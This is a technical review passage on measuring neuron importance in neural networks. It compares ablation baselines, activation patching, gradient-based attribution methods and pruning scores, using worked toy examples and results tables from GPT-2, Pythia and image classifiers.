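Zero can also be a suitable baseline if the network has learned to treat it as a sign that a unit is missing. A network can learn this from dropout, a training technique that sets random units to zero. According to Li and Janson, zero ablation then accurately measures the loss of information. But dropout also trains the network to spread its computation over many units, so it changes how much the network depends on each unit, which is what the experimenter wants to measure.

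### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson divide the damage from ablation into two parts. The first, deletion, is the harm from losing what the unit conveyed about the input. The second, spoofing, is the harm from what the replacement value conveys instead.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible classifier would give each answer a probability of one half. Its loss, measured by how far its predictions diverge from the original ones, would be log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead copies in the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite. Both cases remove the component's correct information, but the second also gives the classifier false information.

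A replacement value can also conflict with the values of the other units, which still carry information about the actual input. The combination may never have occurred in training, so later layers may respond in ways unrelated to the unit's usual role. Resampling is prone to this because a copied value, though realistic on its own, may come from a sentence with a different structure. For example, a value for a verb may end up at the position of a name.

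Li and Janson argue for the best constant on the grounds that zero ablation, mean ablation, resampling and optimal ablation all use a replacement that is independent of the current input. All four methods therefore remove everything the unit conveyed about that input. If one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from the replacement, so the smallest possible damage is the best available estimate of the damage from deletion alone.

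No input-independent replacement can do less damage than the best constant. Resampling amounts to drawing a constant at random for each input, so its average damage cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

They define damage as divergence from the model's original predictions, not from the correct answers. Under this definition no removal can count as an improvement, whereas in the tests of Molchanov and colleagues, removing some feature maps lowered the loss. The definition suits a study of what the model does, including its mistakes, but is less suitable for deciding whether a unit helps the model give correct answers.

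### The test on GPT-2

Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification, a task that many interpretability studies use. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small separately. For counterfactual ablation, they used activations from the same sentence with different names. "Counterfactual mean" in the table is the average activation over such altered sentences.

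| Replacement | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation was bound to do less damage than zero ablation, mean ablation or resampling, so only the size of the difference is informative. For the median component, replacing zero with the optimal constant removes about eight-ninths of the damage. On Li and Janson's account, most of the damage that zero ablation measured in this model was therefore due to spoofing.

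The choice of baseline often changes the rankings, not only the scale of the results. The correlation between zero and counterfactual ablation is 0.590. Optimal ablation comes closest to the counterfactual ranking, with a correlation of 0.907.

Counterfactual ablation is not a ground truth for judging the other methods. Li and Janson regard it as the best of the earlier methods because the paired sentences share most of their words, which limits conflicts inside the model. But the shared words also mean that the copied activation still carries information about the original sentence. On average, counterfactual ablation does over eight times as much damage as optimal ablation, although the two are nearly equal for the median component, so they must differ greatly on a few components. The test covers heads and whole MLP blocks in one small model, not individual neurons.

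### What a model could do without a unit

Replacing a unit with a fitted constant measures how well the model could do without it, which may differ from what the unit does now. Suppose a later layer copies neuron *a* to the output when *a* lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise reads a spare neuron that holds the same information. On every normal input, the network uses *a*. Setting *a* to zero destroys the output, but setting it to 5 switches the network to the spare neuron and preserves the output perfectly, so the optimal removal effect is zero.

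Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring in mechanisms that the model did not previously use for a task. They think this unlikely when the task is complex, because a model that kept many dormant mechanisms would be wasting capacity. That reply is not conclusive, since Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads for this very task, which become active when an experimenter ablates the usual ones. (Backup heads can step in after other kinds of ablation too.)

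They argue that a unit's importance should mean the best performance the model could have achieved without it. With any constant other than the best one, the result partly reflects the choice of constant. The search for the best constant also has little freedom, because all the weights stay fixed. For a neuron that feeds the next layer through its outgoing weights, choosing a constant is the same as deleting the neuron and adjusting the next layer's biases along one direction. Optimal Brain Surgeon allows much more compensation, because it changes all the remaining weights.

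A large optimal removal effect is therefore stronger evidence of dependence than a large zero-ablation effect, because it shows that even the best constant cannot adequately replace the unit's activation. A small optimal removal effect is harder to interpret, because the unit may convey nothing that matters for the task, or the constant may have caused the model to do the task another way.

The baseline also affects tests of whether a circuit, a chosen set of components and connections, is sufficient. Li and Janson compared a circuit for indirect object identification that earlier researchers had worked out by hand with circuits found by an algorithm. Under mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, the algorithm found smaller circuits with 84–85% less damage than the hand-made one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson take this smaller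 gap as support for their method, because the careful manual analysis probably identified the right parts. However, fitted constants help any circuit somewhat to imitate the full model, so a low loss does not by itself show that the circuit is right.

### Setting a neuron to its most common value

Fitting a constant takes a separate search for each unit, whereas peak ablation only requires counting activations. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and replace the activation with the midpoint of the fullest bin. They reason that a neuron has a default value when the input contains nothing it responds to, and that moving it from this default adds noise. They divide the damage into lost information and added noise, much as Li and Janson do.

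They tested the method on the individual numbers in the output of attention heads, which they call attention neurons. They ablated randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10% and repeated this with three random selections. The models were two text generators (OPT and Mistral), a vision transformer for classifying images (ViT) and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words. The table shows accuracy in per cent with half of the attention neurons ablated. For resampling, it gives the best variant for each model.

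| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | ViT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 80.3 | 73.0 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 52.6 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resample | 29.9 | 27.0 | 39.3 | 24.8 |

Peak ablation did best in the three text models, but it beat mean ablation by at most about two percentage points. In the vision transformer, the differences between peak, mean and zero ablation were not statistically significant. With 90% of the neurons ablated, RoBERTa's accuracy was 11.2% with zero ablation and 6.4% with peak ablation. Most attention neurons have activations centred on zero, which explains why the three constants perform so similarly. MLP neurons often have a nonlinear function that favours positive values, so the results may not carry over to them.

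The poor results for resampling should be interpreted cautiously because Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement activations from random characters, random tokens, generated text or random pixels, not from ordinary examples of the same task. The experiment also ablated the same randomly chosen neurons with every method, so it compares how much damage each baseline does but does not test which one ranks neurons correctly.

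A neuron's most common value isn't always the best replacement either. In the network y = 10c + v, neuron v is equally often +1 and −1. Setting it to +1 gives an average squared change of 2 in the output, twice as much as setting it to its mean. In the version with v², setting v to +1 doesn't change the output.

### Corrupting a clean run or restoring a corrupted one

Counterfactual ablation is one direction of activation patching, called noising. It corrupts a unit in a clean run to test whether the unit is necessary. The other direction, denoising, restores a unit in a corrupted run, and Heimersheim and Nanda use it to test whether the unit is sufficient.

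Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measure the effect of denoising with pairs such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" (clean) and "The Colosseum is in" (corrupted). They subtract the model's raw score (logit) for "Rome" from its score for "Paris" in the clean run, the corrupted run and the patched run, and calculate

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

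where each term is the score difference in that run. If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean behaviour.

Noising and denoising can find different units in the same circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Corrupting either the head or the neuron in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. In a corrupted run, restoring the head alone does not restore the behaviour, because the neuron still lacks the word "Peace". Restoring the neuron does, because its clean activation already includes the results of the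 earlier steps, so denoising finds the neuron but not the head.

For the OR gate in the first section, by contrast, only denoising detects the two units. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third case, the ADDER gate, in which both units contribute to a sum.

| How A and B combine | Corrupting one at a time finds | Restoring one at a time finds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | A and B | neither |
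| OR | neither | A and B |
| ADDER | A and B | A and B |

The paper points out that most automatic methods for finding circuits rely on corrupting clean runs, so they cannot fully recover OR gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore uses both directions and compares the results to sort a model's connections into the three types. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during language model training, offers both directions and zero ablation as separate tests. It recommends zero ablation when no suitable pair of prompts exists, but warns that zeros take activations outside their normal range.

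### The corrupted prompt decides what patching finds

Activation patching can detect only units that respond to the difference between the prompts. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda note that when both prompts require a country as the answer, patching misses a unit that detects this requirement. Zero ablation could show that this unit matters.

Zhang and Nanda found this sensitivity when GPT-2 small performed indirect object identification. The known circuit for the task includes three "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name, patching detected at most one of these heads. When they instead corrupted the first mention and the other name, almost every version of the method detected all three.

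The method used to corrupt a word also affects the result. One common method adds random noise to the numbers that represent the word, and another swaps the word for a similar one. On a fact-recall task in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, noise gave a peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as swapping did.

Noise seems to disrupt the model's internal mechanisms as well as remove information. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. After a swap, they attended as usual to the name that had taken its role, but after noise they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide the name movers recovered the full score difference after a swap (an effect of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend swapping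 words where possible.

Some tasks have no suitable swap. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later word by one position, so patching position by position would put the activation for "a" where the activation for "city" belongs. An experimenter could still use a fixed baseline, but it would test everything the unit conveys, not just its response to "not".

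## How do attribution methods score a neuron, and when do they agree with ablation?

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every unit, which becomes impractical as the number of units grows. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in *AtP* for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model. Attribution methods estimate the effects of all these units from one or a few gradient calculations. Some use the same formula as pruning scores and fail in the same cases.

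### One formula for pruning and attribution

The starting point is the straight-line estimate of the change in loss L when a baseline *b* replaces a neuron's activation *a*:

L(b) − L(a) ≈ (b − a) · ∂L/∂a.

If the baseline *b* is zero, the right-hand side is gradient times activation with the sign reversed. If *b* is the neuron's activation on another prompt, the formula estimates the effect of activation patching. Neel Nanda proposed this estimate in 2022 and called it attribution patching. It scores every unit with two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass.

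The first-order Taylor score for pruning is the same estimate with a baseline of zero, apart from the absolute values and the averaging. Kramár and colleagues credit the Taylor step in attribution patching to two 2016 papers, one by Molchanov and colleagues and one by Mikhail Figurnov and colleagues on speeding up image networks. As in the pruning score, Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, one for each pair of prompts.

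| Score | Baseline | Sign | Averaging | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozer and Smolensky's derivative | zero | kept | over the training set | training error |
| Taylor pruning score | zero | dropped for each example | over examples | training loss |
| Gradient times activation, used as an attribution | zero | kept | often none | a chosen output, such as the score of one answer |
| Attribution patching in Kramár and colleagues | activation on another prompt | dropped for each prompt pair | over prompt pairs | loss on the original answer |

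Much of the supposed contrast between pruning and attribution comes from these four choices, but they can change how neurons rank. Suppose neuron p has an activation of 5 on one prompt and 4 on the other, with a gradient of 0.1. Neuron q has activations of 1 and −1, with a gradient of 0.2. With a baseline of zero, the estimated effects have sizes 0.5 for p and 0.2 for q. With the other prompt as the baseline, they are 0.1 and 0.4. A pruning method, which uses the zero baseline, would rank p first, while attribution patching, which uses the other prompt, would rank q first, although both use the same gradients.

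### Where the straight line fails

If a neuron has activation a = 2 and the output is y = min(1, a), then y = 1. Setting the neuron to zero lowers y to 0, so the removal effect is 1. But y is capped at 1, so its slope at a = 2 is 0, and gradient times activation is also 0.

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the actual activation with the average slope between the baseline and that activation. Between 0 and 1 the slope is 1, and between 1 and 2 it is 0, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the same as ablation.

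Gradient times activation can also be much too large. If y = max(0, a − 1) and the activation is 1.1, the output is 0.1, and ablation lowers it to 0. The slope at 1.1 is 1, so the estimate is 1.1, eleven times the true effect. Integrated gradients again gives 0.1, because the slope is 0 until a reaches 1.

Molchanov and colleagues left out the second-order term of the Taylor expansion partly because of the computation it requires. They also argued that the ReLU function, which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero, tends to make that term small. In both examples above, however, the second derivative at the activation is zero and the estimate is still wrong. The error comes from a bend between the activation and the baseline, which can't be detected from any derivative at the activation.

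### Integrated gradients inside the network

For one neuron, with everything else held fixed, integrated gradients is

(a − b) · ∫₀¹ F′(b + t(a − b)) dt = F(a) − F(b),

where F is the output as a function of that neuron's activation. The integral simply adds up the small changes along the path, so the result is always the exact removal effect. But the usual form of the method moves all units from their baselines together, and that gives a different answer when units interact.

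In the capped sum of two neurons from the first section, a neuron's score depends on whether it moves alone or with the other. If one neuron moves from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 1, the sum is never below the cap, so the slope is 0 throughout and the score is 0, the same as the removal effect. This tests whether the neuron is necessary. If both move from 0 to 1 together, the sum reaches the cap halfway, so the average slope is ½ and the output is divided between the neurons, with each scoring ½.

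Scores from the joint path satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline. In such a network, the effects of removing neurons one at a time don't add up to this difference, so no method's scores can both satisfy completeness and match every single-neuron ablation.

Integrated gradients originally scored inputs such as pixels. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended it to hidden units with a measure called conductance. The input changes gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image, and conductance measures how much of the resulting change in output passes through a given unit. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the definition simplifies to

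conductance = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) · (dh/dt) dt,

where *h* is the unit's activation and *t* runs from 0 at the baseline input to 1 at the actual input. A program can therefore take small steps along the path, multiply the slope at each step by the change in the unit's activation, and add up the products. Shrikumar and colleagues call this form neuron integrated gradients. Within any one hidden layer, the conductances add up to the total change in output. The baseline for each unit is its activation on the black image, which need not be zero.

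Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backwards through the network. In its simplest form, it divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed to that unit's input. In the capped sum, the two neurons contribute equally, so each receives half of the output. The method aims to conserve the output from layer to layer, whereas conductance conserves the output's difference from a baseline. DeepLIFT, a related method, passes differences from a baseline backwards and also satisfies completeness. It avoids the integral, but as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

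### Tests against ablation in 2018

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores with ablation. They tested an Inception network, which classifies photographs, on 100 images. For each image, they silenced the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time and recorded how far the network's score for its predicted label fell. They also tested a network that uses 256 filters to classify text as positive or negative.

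The correlations in the table are Pearson correlations, which compare the sizes of the scores rather than their order. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that could use only five filters, chosen by each score, to distinguish five kinds of object. Each accuracy combines results from four such tasks. Internal influence, an earlier method, averages the slope along the path but does not multiply it by the change in activation.

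| Score | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, text | Accuracy with five filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 | 48.5% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% |

Gradient times activation agreed best with ablation in both networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this an artefact, because silencing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient in one large step. But that similarity is an advantage for anyone who wants to know the effect of removing a single filter. The baseline probably also raised its agreement with ablation. They silenced a filter by setting its bias to minus infinity, which makes a ReLU filter output zero, the baseline that gradient times activation assumes. Conductance measures from the filter's activation on a black image. In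 the image network, Dhamdhere and colleagues also seem to have tested each score on its own top ten filters, so each score's correlation may be based on a different set of filters.

Conductance did best at choosing filters for the classifier. The filters it chose therefore carry information about the object, but a new classifier can use information that the original network ignored. Another test silenced filters together, adding them in order of conductance. The network's answer changed after an average of 3.7 filters, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Silencing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the answer for only 5 images.

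Shrikumar and colleagues tested groups of neurons more directly in a network that classifies handwritten digits. In each of two layers, they found the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from those on a black image, and reset them to their black-image values. They then compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores.

| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer |
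|---|---|---|
| Neuron integrated gradients, ten steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 |

Averaging the gradient along a path took 564 seconds, compared with 14 for the plain gradient, and brought no benefit here. Completeness guarantees the correct total only when every neuron in the layer returns to its baseline, so it guarantees nothing when only a tenth of them do. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the plain gradient's good result, because saturation can make its scores inaccurate in other networks.

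### Failures and repairs of attribution patching

Kramár and colleagues looked for units that have a large effect when patched but a small attribution patching score. They found two main causes of this mismatch in language models.

One source of error is saturation in the attention heads. A head compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from others, and a function called softmax turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, small changes to the query hardly affect it, so the gradient is almost zero even if the patch would completely redirect the head's attention. Calculating the new attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, fixes this. Doing so for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

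The other cause is cancellation between a unit's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, it becomes −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. GradDrop corrects for this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate rises to 1.00. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop corrected three neurons that attribution patching had ranked much too low. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times the size of their total effects, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation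 does not explain its low ranking.

AtP* combines both repairs. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters by counting the forward passes needed to find and confirm the units with the largest real effects. Plain attribution patching was more efficient than methods that patch units in groups, and AtP* was better still at finding units that the plain method missed. For neurons scored over many prompts, however, they recommend the plain method because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging reduces it. They also take the gradient at the neuron's output, after its nonlinear function, which makes the rest of the calculation closer to linear.

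This is good evidence that the scores can find the most important neurons. It is weaker evidence that they estimate the size of those neurons' effects accurately, because the study did not compare the estimates with the actual effects. The study also did not count unimportant units with high scores, since patching the top candidates would show that they are unimportant.

Another fix is to use integrated gradients. Edge attribution patching scores the connections between components instead of the components themselves. Its version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, so it can detect an effect even when the output is flat near one of them. EAP-IG changes everything at once, so it can score the whole model in a few passes. For the same reason, its scores may differ from the effect of patching one component alone, as the capped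 sum shows.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead follow a separate path for each attention head. With enough steps this should give the exact patching effect, but they estimate that ten steps per head would take about 25 GPU-days per task on a model with 8 billion parameters. They therefore propose adding the second-order term to the attribution patching estimate:

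L(b) − L(a) ≈ (b − a) · g + ½ (b − a)² · h,

where *g* is the slope and *h* is the second derivative. (For a head, whose output is a list of numbers, *h* is a matrix.) Optimal Brain Damage uses the same kind of curvature term for weights. The correction costs one extra backward pass per head. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path into several steps and correct each one. In the example y = min(1, a) with a = 2, a single correction achieves nothing because the second derivative is zero, while five equal steps give an effect of 0.8, against the true value of 1.

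Their error measure is the average error in the scores of the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The tasks are indirect object identification (IOI) and recalling facts.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
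| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The correction works well for IOI in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia, a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. On factual recall, most of the error remains. This is surprising, because both the stepwise correction and integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller.

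A score can be wrong in size and still put the heads in roughly the right order. For factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, where the error is among the largest, the rank correlation between attribution patching and activation patching is 0.72. In Pythia-410M it is as low as 0.35. These are Kendall correlations, which are usually lower than the Spearman correlations common in pruning studies. Individual heads can still be ranked far from their correct position. For example, a GPT-2 head that detects repeated words ranks 7th by its real effect on IOI but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moves it up to 12th.

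Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patched unit. Zhang and Wang found that the full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, which comes from the unit's own nonlinear function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. A neuron's activation function therefore doesn't indicate whether its score is reliable. Zhang and Wang argue that local repairs like those in AtP* are incomplete for this reason, but they left AtP* out of the comparison because it scores smaller units. Their own correction reduced the error by only 2–7% for neurons measured after their nonlinear function.

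They also propose dividing the size of the second-order term by the first-order estimate to flag scores that may be wrong. In Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of the scores that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged scores were that wrong. The ratio is more useful for choosing which units to patch than for correcting a published ranking.

Other recent fixes include RelP (relevance patching, 2025), which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, and Guided-AP (2026), which patches a few units exactly and uses the results to correct the estimates for the rest. A fix that works for one purpose can reduce accuracy for another. For example, GIM, a method for finding connections, was less accurate than plain attribution patching for single heads on 12 of the 13 tasks in Zhang and Wang's comparison.

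### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods cannot reliably answer certain questions about a model. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of other features.

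The proof requires that the baseline include values outside the neighbourhood of the input under study, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near that input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second condition.

Suppose two models each take one feature, and both output 0 at the baseline, where the feature is 0, and 1 at the actual input, where it is 1. As the feature increases from 0 to 1, the first model's output rises steadily, while the second's rises to 1.5 and is falling when the feature reaches 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 for both, so the score cannot show whether a small increase in the feature from its actual value would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two local behaviours, a model with one and a model with the other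 can receive identical scores. In the worst case, then, a test that uses only the score to tell the behaviours apart does no better than random guessing.

The theorem does not prove that the scores are wrong for every trained network, but Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could predict the effect of slightly changing a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

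The theorem does not apply to linear models, or to the plain gradient when changes are sufficiently small, because the gradient measures exactly how the output responds to such changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with the feature altered, which for a neuron means ablation or patching. Gradient times activation and attribution patching are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them, but they have the problems with saturation and curvature described above.

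The theorem concerns input features, but the argument should carry over to hidden units, since the later layers are a function of their activations. The theorem also mainly addresses a different question from what happens when a feature is removed. In the example with one feature, setting the feature to its baseline lowers the output by 1 in both models, as the score predicts. With several units, interactions can make the score differ from the effect of removal. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also claims that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

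### Attribution as a pruning score

Pruning methods have in turn borrowed from attribution. *SInGE* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) scores a neuron by shrinking its weights towards zero in small steps. At each step it multiplies the size of the remaining weights by the size of the gradient, and the score is the sum of these products. This catches neurons that look unimportant at first but whose gradient grows as their weights shrink.

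Because the score uses sizes, it loses the completeness of integrated gradients and gains a different property. If W is the neuron's weight vector and F the network's output, then

|F(W) − F(0)| ≤ ∫₀¹ ‖W‖ · ‖∇F(tW)‖ dt.

The score approximates the right-hand side, up to a constant factor and the error from using finite steps. The right-hand side is an upper limit on the removal effect, so a low score is a good reason to delete a neuron. A high score does not show that the network needs the neuron, because the output may change along the way and then return to its starting value.

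The next table gives the accuracy of ResNet-56, an image network, on CIFAR-10 after pruning without retraining. The full network reaches 93.5%.

| Score | 75% of parameters removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 42.4% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Gradient size | 77.7% | 28.3% | 10.0% |
| Weight size × gradient size | 92.4% | 90.3% | 10.0% |
| The same, summed along the path | 93.2% | 92.8% | 85.4% |

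Summing along the path changes accuracy by less than one percentage point at the smallest cut and by a very large amount at the biggest. This fits the method's rationale that a local gradient should matter less the further the network moves from its trained state. The result still needs independent confirmation, because these accuracies are remarkably high for networks without retraining. Yvinec and colleagues also report 92.6% after removing 85% of the parameters and then retraining for 1,000 steps, slightly lower than their figure without retraining.

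Relevance propagation can also provide a pruning score. An engineer adds up the relevance that reaches each filter over a sample of inputs and deletes the filters with the least. If relevance is conserved, every layer has the same total, which makes layers easier to compare. Molchanov and colleagues had to rescale their Taylor scores to make layers comparable. But conservation does not guarantee that the ranking matches the damage from removing each filter, as the capped sum shows.

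## Does a neuron's importance change with the behaviour and data being measured?

Every importance score measures or estimates a change in some quantity, called its target. The target may be the loss on the correct labels, the model's own output, the accuracy on one class, the probability of certain words, or a behaviour such as refusing a harmful request. Changing the target can change the size and even the sign of a neuron's score when the network, formula and baseline stay the same.

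### One neuron and five targets

Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each question, and one neuron raises the probability of whichever answer is already more likely. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on question 1 and 0.2 on question 2. Ablating the neuron moves both probabilities to 0.5.

| Target | Change when the neuron is ablated |
|---|---|
| Loss on the correct answer, question 1 | +0.47 |
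| Loss on the correct answer, question 2 | −0.92 |
| Average loss over both questions | −0.22 |
| Divergence from the intact model's predictions | +0.19 on each question |
| Probability of the intact model's preferred answer | −0.30 on each question |

The neuron raises the average loss, so an engineer judging by that measure should delete it. But removing it changes the model's predictions by the same amount on both questions, so anyone explaining the model's behaviour would have to mention it.

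The result also depends on the mix of questions. If more than about two-thirds of them resembled question 1, ablation would raise the average loss and the neuron would count as useful. At 80%, the model's confidence would match the frequency of the answers, and the average loss would rise by 0.19, the same as the divergence. In general, when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the answers, the average rise in loss equals the average divergence.

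The two targets can agree in a well-trained language model. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that silencing "universal" neurons, which recur in similar form in separately trained copies of a model, did more damage on both targets than silencing other neurons.

The neurons that look important can differ even between two measures of behaviour that seem almost identical. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question by giving the correct letter a probability of 0.4, the three wrong letters 0.4 in total, and all other words 0.2. One neuron makes the model reply with a letter at all, and ablating it halves the probability of every letter. The probability of the correct letter falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the neuron looks important by that measure. But the correct letter's share of the four letters' total probability stays at half, because the neuron does not help the model choose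 between them.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, therefore use the correct letter's share as the target. They ranked the MLP neurons of LLaMA 2-7B by integrated gradients, then silenced neurons that helped with a task and doubled the activations of neurons that hindered it. Intervening on 100 neurons, 0.03% of the total, cut accuracy by an average of 51.4% of its original value over four language tasks. The same procedure with the correct answer's plain probability as the target cut it by 35.4%. These figures are somewhat inflated because, for every method, Li and colleagues tried different mixes of helpful and harmful neurons and reported the best result. They also found that some neurons helped with one task and hindered another.

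### The dispute over selective neurons

In 2018, a dispute about image networks turned largely on the choice of target. Some units respond mainly to one class of image, and researchers had often studied these units because they are easy to interpret. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether networks depend on them more than on other units. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

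selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its mean activation on all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit with means of 6 and 2 has a selectivity of 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues set each unit to zero and recorded the rise in test loss over all classes. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues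 concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that explaining networks by studying such units could be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test but also measured accuracy on each class separately. One unit in their AlexNet, which sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, responded to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes of equal size, these two losses together lower overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

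More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. Zhou and colleagues found that removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units, as in the earlier study, but caused a larger drop in the most affected class. The size of a unit's weights predicted both the overall drop and the largest class drop, and they suggest this may help explain why weight size works well as a pruning score.

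The worst result out of 365 classes will look bad partly by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. To test for this, the researchers compared real units with random combinations of units from the same layer. Removing a random combination did less damage to its worst-affected class, so chance alone cannot explain the result. They also removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. After ten removals, accuracy on that class had fallen by more than 40 percentage points on average, while removing random units hardly changed it.

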